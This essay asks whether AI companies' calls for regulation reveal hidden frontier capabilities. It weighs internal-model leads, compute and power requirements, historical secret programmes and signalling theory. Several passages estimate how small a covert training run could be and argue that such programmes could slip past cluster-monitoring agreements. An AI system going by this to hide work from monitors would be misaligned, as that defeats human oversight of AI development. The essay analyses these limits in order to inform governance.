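OpenAI's losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that flat stretch may explain the bend. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The bend coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to know that this is the cause, but considers it the leading explanation. If gw is right, OpenAI has been catching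 up, and its losses will probably fall more slowly once it has used up its backlog of ideas. The same lead of 0.029 would then correspond to more months than it does today.

If this account is right, OpenAI's researchers spent up to two years accumulating useful methods before their full effect appeared in any model. Outsiders who looked only at released models would have underestimated how much the company knew.

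OpenAI's leaders can also use the curve to make forecasts. Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate, it could go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. Someone who trusts that extrapolation could reasonably call for limits without having seen a model at 0.70.

### What unreleased models have done in mathematics

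An unreleased model's results are harder to dismiss than index scores. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The Xena Project found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

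OpenAI's staff thus had a tool that could do original mathematics in bulk while nobody outside could use it, but the public may not have waited long for something similar. Pachocki associates the start of groundbreaking mathematical results with a loss of about 0.76, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, has a loss of 0.761. This suggests that customers got a model with equally strong pretraining about six weeks after the manuscripts appeared. gw also guesses that either Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining produced one of OpenAI's mathematical results. The internal version may still have had extra RL that made it better at proofs than the product.

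On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

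The proof is weaker evidence of a gap between internal and public models than its fame suggests. Anthropic calls all its models Claude, so the credit to Claude does not by itself show whether Alpöge needed an unreleased one. Alpöge also guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A customer with the same model might not have found the proof without a specialist's guidance.

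Both companies had every reason to publicise these proofs, but they were more guarded about a discovery in cryptography. On December 5, they announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the US government first, and they are still withholding the names of the algorithms and their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

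This case fits the suspicion better than the proofs do, because insiders knew about an alarming ability for a time before the public did. But a lead of years is not needed to explain it. Two competitors made such discoveries separately, as one would expect if current frontier models had just become good enough.

### What inside knowledge is worth

Buck and Anders estimated a related advantage in spring 2026, after Anthropic had published its test results for Mythos Preview. They compared a job at a frontier company, including its private information, with a crystal ball that shows everything Buck would know *n* months from now, and asked what *n* would make the two equally useful in making AI go well. Buck's answer was 2.5 months, close to the median answer of the company staff Buck had asked, though Buck was not very sure of it.

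The figure doesn't measure how far internal models are ahead, because Buck thinks the most valuable private information is about safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and handle bad behaviour. He ranks knowledge of what new models can do second and knowledge of algorithms last, partly because open-weight models are not far behind and outsiders can learn much about training from them. An employee also sees inside only one company, and not all of it. Buck guesses that a technical employee gets more than half of the information that a chief executive has and an outside researcher lacks. Buck is also unusually well connected for an outsider and hears a lot of gossip, so most people would need a larger *n*.

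Allowing for those differences, Buck's estimate of 2.5 months is close to the late 2026 figures, which suggest a lead of about two months for OpenAI and three to five for Anthropic. There is less secrecy now than in the spring. Anyone can look up the losses of internal models that are only weeks old, which outsiders could not do when Buck made the estimate.

Other changes favour insiders. Anthropic's lead on AECI grew between August and November, although Buck and Anders had expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). At that pace, an outsider 2.5 months behind misses as many points of progress as one nearly five months behind did before.

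## What limits how far secret work can get ahead

A lead of a few months is a normal part of developing the next product. A lead of years would need a programme with its own chips, electricity, data and skilled staff, and everyone involved would have to keep it secret throughout. Outsiders can observe some of these requirements much more easily than others.

### Chips and electricity

One way to get years ahead would be to use far more computing power than anyone else. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continues, the record will be about 35 times higher in three years. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. A secret programme that wanted the record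 capacity of 2029 now would have to use today's chips, which would draw roughly 33 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI chips together draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's consumption.

The programme would also have to buy the chips. Analysts measure the world's stock in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 processor. The total passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and Epoch AI has since put it at around 20 million. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026.

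These estimates are possible because only a few companies sell such chips in quantity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a method that combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and press coverage. It would probably miss a few thousand chips, but a buyer seeking a large share of world production would be hard to overlook.

Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest belongs to or serves thousands of other organisations, and no outsider has a full list of their projects. Epoch AI's records of individual data centres and chip clusters cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to Tech Jacks Solutions'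 *Epoch AI*. A secret programme using 1% of the world's chips, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents, could plausibly go unnoticed among these projects. That is fewer than OpenAI uses, but enough to train a very good model.

### Training runs are smaller than outsiders thought

A secret programme looked easier to hide after Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Some had taken considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thinks outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs. Days earlier, former White House AI adviser David Sacks had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise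 Costs* (2026).

The difference affects how large an installation outsiders would have to look for. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That is about one in every 700 of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. The servers would draw about 40 megawatts, or 4% of the power of Colossus 2. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would need ten times as many chips and about 400 megawatts, so outsiders would have far fewer places to search.

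According to a note posted by the programmer Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Many governments and large companies could afford a training run costing a few tens of millions of dollars.

The total is also a poor guide to how good a model is. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI and Grok 4 scored 147.4, although Grok 4 had apparently used more than seven times as much computation. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, but even if they are far off, Grok 4 did not have the lead that its computing budget would suggest. An outsider who learned how many chips a hidden programme had therefore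 could not work out from that alone how capable its model was.

McCandlish's statement covers only "most" models and some that advanced the frontier, so the very strongest may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov thinks newer methods may have cut the requirement threefold, in which case a developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5 and more to match Fable 5.2. That would be a run of the size worked out above.

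backslashN's post on the forum LessWrong called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such plan would let everyone publish better training methods, on the assumption that monitors would watch every cluster big enough to use them. If a smaller cluster is enough, an unmonitored group can use the published methods. Another reply concluded that covert projects are easier than the plan's designers had assumed.

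The disclosure makes it easier to hide a programme close to the frontier, but getting far ahead takes more than one training run. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it to try out ideas, generate training data and run RL. McCandlish's figure includes the RL for each finished model, as backslashN notes, but leaves out the experiments the company ran to learn how to train it.

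### Getting ahead by better methods

A secret programme that cannot get years' worth of extra chips needs better methods to get ahead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast such methods improve. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year, and Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025.

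Compounded over three years, those rates give improvements of 22-fold, 27-fold and 64-fold. A programme three years ahead in methods alone would therefore need only about a twentieth to a sixtieth of the computation everyone else needs for the same performance. Its staff would have had to make, on their own and in secret, the discoveries that will take the rest of the field three years.

A small programme would have particular trouble finding some algorithmic improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little or even harm in small training runs and help only in large ones. To take an invented example, a design that uses only part of the network for each token might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. Researchers who could run only small tests might discard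 it. Davidson asks whether this effect would stop AI from rapidly accelerating its own development, and expects it to matter little there because companies probably measure their progress at large scale every few months, which a small secret programme could not do.

The first group to have AI that does research could pull ahead without buying a conspicuous number of chips. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of finding them, even if training runs do not grow much. But as far as anyone can tell, the frontier companies have the best AI for research, and by their own figures, their internal models are only months ahead of public ones.

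### Data, staff and silence

Data is the easiest of a secret programme's needs to hide. Anyone can copy text from the public web, and site owners would see just another crawler. RL takes more work because it needs environments, sets of tasks with software to score each attempt. Anthropic uses thousands of them, according to 机器之心. A secret programme could write its own environments, increasingly with AI's help, but it would get no customer feedback on where its models fail.

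Staff are harder to hide, because relatively few people have trained a frontier model, and they know one another, change employers and talk. If a secret programme hired even 50 of the best researchers, their colleagues would wonder where they had gone.

Companies have also struggled to keep much smaller secrets. Q* and Mythos Preview reached the press before OpenAI and Anthropic were ready to announce them. Those secrets lasted months, and a programme that ran for years would give people many more chances to make a mistake or decide to talk. This evidence is biased because it cannot include secrets that never leaked. The best way to correct for that is to look at old secrets that held and only later became public.

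### Three older secrets

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, realised that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. This is the idea behind public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both discoveries secret until December 1997.

GCHQ kept the secret for 27 years, but its lead was much shorter. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea and four on the method. For the next twenty years, the agency was hiding only the fact that it had been first. It had also made little use of the discovery while it was ahead, so its technical advantage hadn't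 grown.

Differential cryptanalysis, another secret from the same period, gave its holders a much longer lead. It is a way of attacking a cipher by studying how small differences between messages affect the encrypted text. A team at IBM knew the technique by 1974 and designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard to resist it. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, also knew the technique, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed this history in 1994.

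IBM and the NSA thus stayed about sixteen years ahead of academic researchers on an important technique. The standard's suspiciously strong resistance to Biham and Shamir's attack was a public clue, but nobody outside knew enough to recognise it until academics had reinvented the attack.

A few people could work out either discovery with little equipment and write it down in a few pages. Few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, so someone else was unlikely to find the same thing soon. GCHQ and the NSA could enforce silence by law and did not need to sell anything to fund their research. IBM did sell products, but it could sell a stronger cipher without explaining why it was strong.

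A single trick for training AI might meet some of these conditions, because a few people can keep it to themselves and their company can sell the resulting model without revealing it. But thousands of well-paid researchers at competing companies are looking for such tricks, which makes a sixteen-year lead very unlikely. Testing their ideas also takes many chips, and so involves more people. And to pay for all this, the companies must keep selling better models, which competitors can study.

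The closest present-day parallel is the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found with unreleased models. Unlike IBM, both companies have said publicly that they found something. They made their discoveries separately, so a third company might well make one too.

The atomic bomb project is the better comparison for a programme that needs factories, power and many people. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission and found that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. In April he wrote to Stalin that they must be working in secret on a bomb.

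Flerov was right about the project, but he could not tell from the Americans' silence how far it had got. The first controlled chain reaction did not come until that December, and the first bomb test was more than three years away. Flerov's letter was not Moscow's only source, since Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research there.

The Manhattan Project, as the American effort became known, is nevertheless the strongest precedent for the suspicion about AI. More than 100,000 people worked on it, most without knowing its purpose. With wartime censorship and a great deal of money, the government hid this industrial programme from the public for about three years, until after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Hiding a project from a determined rival is harder than hiding it from the public, and the Soviet Union learned about this one from spies who worked inside it.

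AI companies, by contrast, work in peacetime with investors, customers and suppliers who expect information, but they too have become quieter about their methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Companies still usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes. Flerov could learn something from physicists' silence because they had previously published freely. Silence about training methods is now so common that outsiders can infer little from it about any one company. It would be more informative if a group of researchers who had always published all stopped at once.

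### How soon competitors catch up

AI researchers today seem to catch up much faster than the cryptographers did. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If companies that started behind can match the leaders' models in four months, the leaders' methods probably do not keep them ahead for years.

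In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. An open-weight model took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which came out in September 2024. Later open-weight models matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 6. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each generation of AI, but their data covers only three generations, and they chose a different set of benchmarks for each.

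Benchmarks may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can train a model on tasks very similar to those in a public benchmark. The open-weight Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on the group's own combined score, but the group still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

A bigger problem is that these comparisons measure the delay only from the date a company releases its model. The best internal models in late 2026 are about two to six months ahead of public ones, so an open-weight model might arrive six to ten months after a frontier company first has something equally good. The delay was longer for reasoning models. The first open-weight model to match o1-preview on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks came out in May 2025, about eighteen months after the first press reports on Q*. This is the longest lead among these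 cases, but it is well short of the lead of several years that some people suspect.

Distillation weakens the argument further, because a follower can reproduce some of a leader's abilities by training on its model's answers, without discovering how the leader achieved them. Four months may therefore be the time it takes to copy a product, and the underlying method may stay secret for longer. A hidden programme would sell no product, so competitors would have no answers to train on and might not even know that the result was possible.

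But some of the lag has nothing to do with secret methods. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, less than a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. With as many chips as OpenAI, Moonshot might have reached that score sooner.

Independent discovery by others would limit a hidden programme's lead, and there is some evidence that it would happen. According to Cloutier and colleagues, by the middle of 2024, before OpenAI had released o1, every major AI laboratory was publishing research on letting models use more computation when they answer a question. Competitors were thus already exploring the approach behind o1 before o1 was available to copy. Without it, they might have taken longer, but they would probably not have needed many years.

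### Whether governments have secret frontier models

A government could avoid some of the pressures that lead companies to disclose their research. It does not need customers or investors, can classify research, and can punish employees who leak it. It could also pay for a frontier-sized training run. At about $30,000 each, 29,000 H100s would cost around $900 million, which a large state could hide in a secret budget.

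Governments, however, appear to depend on companies for frontier models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In 2026 officials also sought help from OpenAI's experts in assessing GPT-5.6, and the government got access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Officials would have had less reason to want any of this if they had a much better model of their own, although officials in one agency might not know about a secret programme in another.

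Companies control about 80% of the computing power of leading AI supercomputers, according to an Epoch AI study described in Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. Governments, universities and everyone else share the rest. This is weak evidence against a secret government cluster, because a dataset built from public information would probably miss one. It is better evidence against a government programme large enough to outspend the companies on research.

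A government could more easily adapt a company's model in secret, for example by training it further on classified material. The adapted model might be years ahead of anything public at a specialised task such as breaking a particular kind of cipher, where the NSA and GCHQ have decades of unpublished knowledge to add. Its general ability would still come mostly from the company's model, and would be at most months ahead of what the company sells.

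## What a call for regulation can tell a listener

An AI programme years ahead of everyone else's would be hard to build and hard to hide, so a listener has good reason to start out doubting that one exists. A company's call for regulation could still shift that view, but how far it should depends on how likely the company would have been to make the same call if it had nothing to hide.

### The call as evidence

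Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is false. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls news "neutral" if it is equally probable whatever the truth is. Neutral news has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave beliefs unchanged even if it sounds dramatic.

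Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a large undisclosed capability. A company with one has a 60% chance of calling for regulation, and a company without one has a 40% chance. The listener also considers a costly act, such as giving up a profitable product, which has a 20% chance with the capability and a 2% chance without it. These figures are only illustrative. For 1,000 such companies, they work out as follows:

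| | All companies | Call for regulation | Take the costly act |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the capability | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Without it | 900 | 360 | 18 |
| Share with the capability | 10% | 14% | 53% |

The call has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, so it raises the chance that a company has something to hide from 10% to only about 14%. The costly act has a ratio of 10 and raises that chance from 10% to about 53%. Companies with something to hide are less likely to take the costly act than to make the call, but the act is much better evidence because companies with nothing to hide hardly ever take it.

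Precaution and self-interest both make a call for regulation more likely even without a hidden capability, which weakens the call as evidence. Assuming that nobody would ask for rules without having seen something alarming means replacing the 40% chance of such a call with a figure close to zero. If that figure were 1%, the likelihood ratio would be 60, and a call would raise the chance of a hidden capability to 87%.

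The starting probability matters just as much, and it depends on what the listener suspects. A listener might start with a 1% chance that there is a secret programme years ahead of the field. The same call would raise that to 1.5%, and the costly act would raise it to 9%.

Several calls are stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Five independent calls, each with a ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise a 10% chance to 46%. But company leaders read the same news, respond to the same incidents and sign the same letters. Once a listener knows that a public event prompted the first call, the next four may add almost no evidence.

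### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not in itself harm the speaker, whether it is true or false. Such a statement can still be worth believing. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be bored in a job that was too easy and miserable in one that was too hard, she has no reason to lie, so the company can ask her.

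Suppose instead that the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will then always claim high ability, so the company learns nothing from her claim. In Farrell and Rabin's example, the company initially considers high and low ability equally likely, and it loses more by giving the demanding job to someone of low ability than by giving the undemanding job to someone of high ability. It therefore gives Sally the undemanding job whatever she says. If she has high ability, she loses too, because anything she could say to prove it, a less able Sally would also say.

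Heads of AI companies may want the same law whether or not they know an alarming secret. If so, they will all ask for it, and those who do know one cannot prove it by asking. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, states the general result that cheap talk cannot change what the listener does if speakers want the same response whatever they know.

The speaker's and listener's interests usually overlap in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such a speaker can convey only a range in which the truth lies. A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose the danger from a company's unreleased systems is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match that number. The company's head knows the number and wants the rules to be 10 points stricter than the regulator would choose if it knew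 the number too. The regulator knows about this bias.

The head can't credibly report an exact number. If the true number is 50, the head will report 60. The regulator, expecting this, will subtract 10, so the head will report 70 instead, and so on. But the head can credibly say "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator responds to "low" with a strictness of 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30, and to "high" with 65, the middle of the range from 30 to 100. If the number is exactly 30, the head wants a strictness of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so either word suits the head equally. Below 30 the head prefers to say "low", because 65 would be too strict even for someone who wants strict rules, and above 30 the head prefers to say "high".

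The regulator who hears "high" therefore learns only that the danger is somewhere between 30 and 100. If the head wanted rules only 5 points too strict, three messages would be credible, dividing the scale at about 13 and 47. At 25 points or more, the regulator would learn nothing about the danger from the head's message.

The direction of the bias also matters. If the head wanted rules 10 points too weak, the boundary would be at 70, and "high" would mean a danger between 70 and 100. A warning is more alarming from someone who would rather not give it. Listeners disagree about AI companies partly because they disagree about which way the companies are biased. Someone who thinks a company advertises its products by calling them dangerous will learn less from its warnings than someone who thinks it wants to avoid regulation.

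Sobel also describes research on speakers who know about several things. Such a speaker may be credible about which of two quantities is larger, even when the listener could not trust a claim about the size of either. A company head who wants more attention for every kind of AI risk might therefore be credible in saying that hacking is a more urgent danger than biological weapons.

These models assume that speakers lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. They also point out that a listener can always consistently treat cheap talk as meaningless, but that people usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?"

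A call for regulation is not strong evidence of a secret system, even if the executive making it is completely honest. One executive may be worried by public trends and another by an internal model, and a listener who believes both may still be unable to tell which is which.

### Costly signals

A listener who cannot tell the two executives apart by their words might be able to do so by their actions. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers could recognise productive workers before hiring them. In Spence's example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to an employer, and each worker in the other is worth 2. Education doesn't make either group more productive, but the less productive group finds it harder. Getting an amount *y* of education takes *y* in money and effort for that group and only *y*/2 for the other.

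Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education is left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would earn without it. A more productive worker is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only the productive workers get the education, so the employer was right to pay more for it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work equally well. Below 1, the less productive workers would get the education too, and above 2, nobody would.

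So an act can require a great sacrifice and the employer can still learn nothing from it. If education were an equal burden for both groups, they would make the same choice, and the employer could not tell them apart. Likewise, an AI company's sacrifice is evidence of a hidden capability only if a company without that capability would have had to sacrifice more or would have gained less in return.

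A pause in training would be some evidence that a company secretly has a far stronger model, because it could keep improving its products from that model during the pause, while a company without one might fall behind. But a pause also does little harm to a company whose new chips are late or whose next training run is not ready. When Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model for at least six weeks, outsiders could not work out how much the delay set the company back without knowing when it would otherwise have started.

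A sacrifice can also be good evidence of sincere fear but poor evidence of a secret, because people may give up money out of fear of the public trend alone. If this raises the chance of a sacrifice without a hidden capability from 2% to 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2. A sacrifice would then raise a 10% chance of a large undisclosed capability to only 18%.

Spence's employers have another advantage over the public, because they see how well each worker performs after hiring and can correct their beliefs about what education indicates about a worker. People who hear a call for regulation may not learn for years, if ever, what research the company had at the time, so they get few chances to correct figures such as the 60% and 40% above.

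Reputation can partly replace a costly signal. Spence points out that people who expect to be in a market repeatedly have a reason to report accurately, because others will remember. The heads of AI companies often speak in public, and a reputation for false alarms would hurt them. But this restrains them only where someone can eventually check what they said, as with a prediction about next year's models. It is hardly possible to check a remark that AI is "more dangerous than people realise".

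### What silence reveals

Some statements cannot be faked, or carry heavy penalties if false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes the theory of such statements, in which speakers can withhold information but not lie, from the theory of cheap talk. When lying is impossible, listeners can learn from what a speaker leaves out.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may keep quiet or be vague, but may not lie. If buyers treated an unlabelled box as average and paid for 50 apples, the seller would label every box with more than 50 to get the full price. Buyers would then realise that unlabelled boxes hold at most 50 apples, and 25 on average, so the seller would also label those with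 more than 25. This continues until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. By the same logic, they take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six.

Milgrom reached the same result without reference to any particular product. If a buyer can tell that a salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume the worst about it, and the salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom also considered the case where the buyer has time for only a few of many facts. The salesman will present the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the least favourable fact presented. This is a sensible way to read a company's announcement that reports five benchmarks out of fifty.

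People use a version of this argument when they conclude that a company's internal models must be frightening because the company won't discuss them. The argument depends on conditions that AI companies often do not meet.

One condition for the result, as Grossman notes, is that disclosure costs nothing. Disclosure hurts an AI company mainly by letting rivals learn from what it publishes. Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, calls information proprietary if disclosing it would lower the value of the company's future cash flows. In Grossman's example, suppose that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and that labelling it costs as much as 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples will leave their boxes unlabelled, and buyers will pay for 10, the average in those boxes. A seller with exactly 20 gets the value of 10 apples with or without a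 label. If labelling cost as much as 50 apples, nobody would do it, and unlabelled boxes would hold 50 apples on average.

Verrecchia (1983) presents the general form of this result, in which managers disclose only news good enough to justify the cost of disclosing it. That cost may fall over time, which lowers the threshold and leads them to release information they had been holding back. This fits a company that guards a training method until its competitors have found it too. Its earlier silence would have shown only that the method was worth protecting, not that it was years ahead of anyone else's.

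The argument also fails when the audience cannot tell whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose labelling is free again, but half of the sellers have never counted their apples and can't prove it. A seller with a poor box can now pass for one who doesn't know. Sellers who know they have fewer than about 41 apples keep quiet, and buyers pay for about 41 when a box has no label. If only a tenth of sellers hadn't counted, that threshold would be about 24. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* similarly finds that companies withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether they have received information.

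An AI company that publishes nothing about a dangerous ability may have found it, tested for it and found nothing, or never tested for it. Outsiders could learn more from this silence if they knew which tests the company had run, even without the results. That is one reason to have an external assessor work inside the company.

Both versions of the argument also depend on everyone agreeing about what counts as good news. More apples are better for both Grossman's buyers and his sellers, but a much stronger AI model is good news for investors and may be bad news for a regulator. Silence from a company that wants to impress investors suggests that it has no breakthrough to announce, but if the company mainly wants to avoid restrictions, it may have one. A listener who considers only the regulator will therefore overestimate the chance that a silent company is hiding a breakthrough.

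Real audiences don't always treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold a piece of information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A company with bad test results may therefore gain by saying nothing, even though a fully rational audience would infer that the results were bad.

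### What makes a call informative

A call for regulation is strong evidence of a hidden capability when a company without that capability would have been unlikely to make the call. A listener can judge this by asking whether the call binds the company now, loses it money or market position, is specific, differs from the speaker's earlier statements, and comes with facts that others can check.

A company that asks for a law isn't bound by it unless a legislature passes it. If the law would cost the company $1 billion but has a 5% chance of passing, the expected cost of asking for it is $50 million, and favourable publicity may be worth more than that. Signing the July 2026 letter, for instance, did not require the signatories to slow down. A company that adopts the proposed rule for itself, in a contract or under a regulator's supervision, bears the cost of complying from the first day.

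Grossman's work on warranties suggests another way for a company to bind itself. A lawyer who cannot prove their skill to a client can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss, because both sides will be able to see who won. An AI company that expects dangerous models within a year could likewise agree in advance to stop a particular kind of training if a model reaches a stated score on an outside test. But a company that did not expect to reach the score would give up little by making the same promise, so the promise would be better evidence of caution than of a hidden model.

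A listener can often learn more from a company's loss of market position than from its loss of money, because rivals may keep what they gain. A rule that applies to every company may do little harm to the one that proposes it, or even help it against smaller competitors. It is harder to explain by self-interest why a company would give up a product that its rivals still sell. But the listener has to check that the product was profitable, since the company may have wanted an excuse to drop one that was losing money.

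Almost any company could make a general request to "regulate AI", whether or not it had a secret. A company is much less likely to ask for restrictions on one named ability by a certain date if it has no particular reason to worry about that ability. Suppose the chance of such a request is 5% if the company has a relevant hidden capability and 1% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 5, compared with 1.5 for the general call, and the request raises the probability of a hidden capability from 10% to 36%. Specific requests also give outsiders something to look for. But Sobel and Crawford's model gives a reason not to take precise claims at face value, because a biased speaker can exaggerate precisely too. Details are better evidence when someone could later show that they were false.

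Someone who has asked for regulation every year for a decade will probably ask again this year, whatever happens inside the company, so another call has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A reversal by a longtime opponent of regulation is more surprising and therefore potentially more informative. The listener still has to ask what else changed, such as a public accident, a new competitor or a threat of harsher legislation. The same applies to a sudden change of tone, such as Amodei's in September 2026, which followed the Hugging Face attack.

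Checkable facts can make a call for regulation almost irrelevant as evidence of a company's lead. In 2017, Musk said he had access to cutting-edge AI, but his audience had to guess what that meant. Because OpenAI and Anthropic published losses in late 2026, outsiders did not have to judge the companies' leads by how worried their executives sounded.

If a company calls for limits and publishes test results alarming enough to explain the call, listeners may have less reason to suspect that it is hiding an undisclosed system. A call is more puzzling when the company makes a real sacrifice, gives no adequate public reason and refuses outside inspection.

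## The explanation from self-interest

The more a company stands to gain from a rule, the weaker its call for that rule is as evidence of secret research advances. Companies in other industries have profited from rules on their own products, and economists have identified several ways this can happen.

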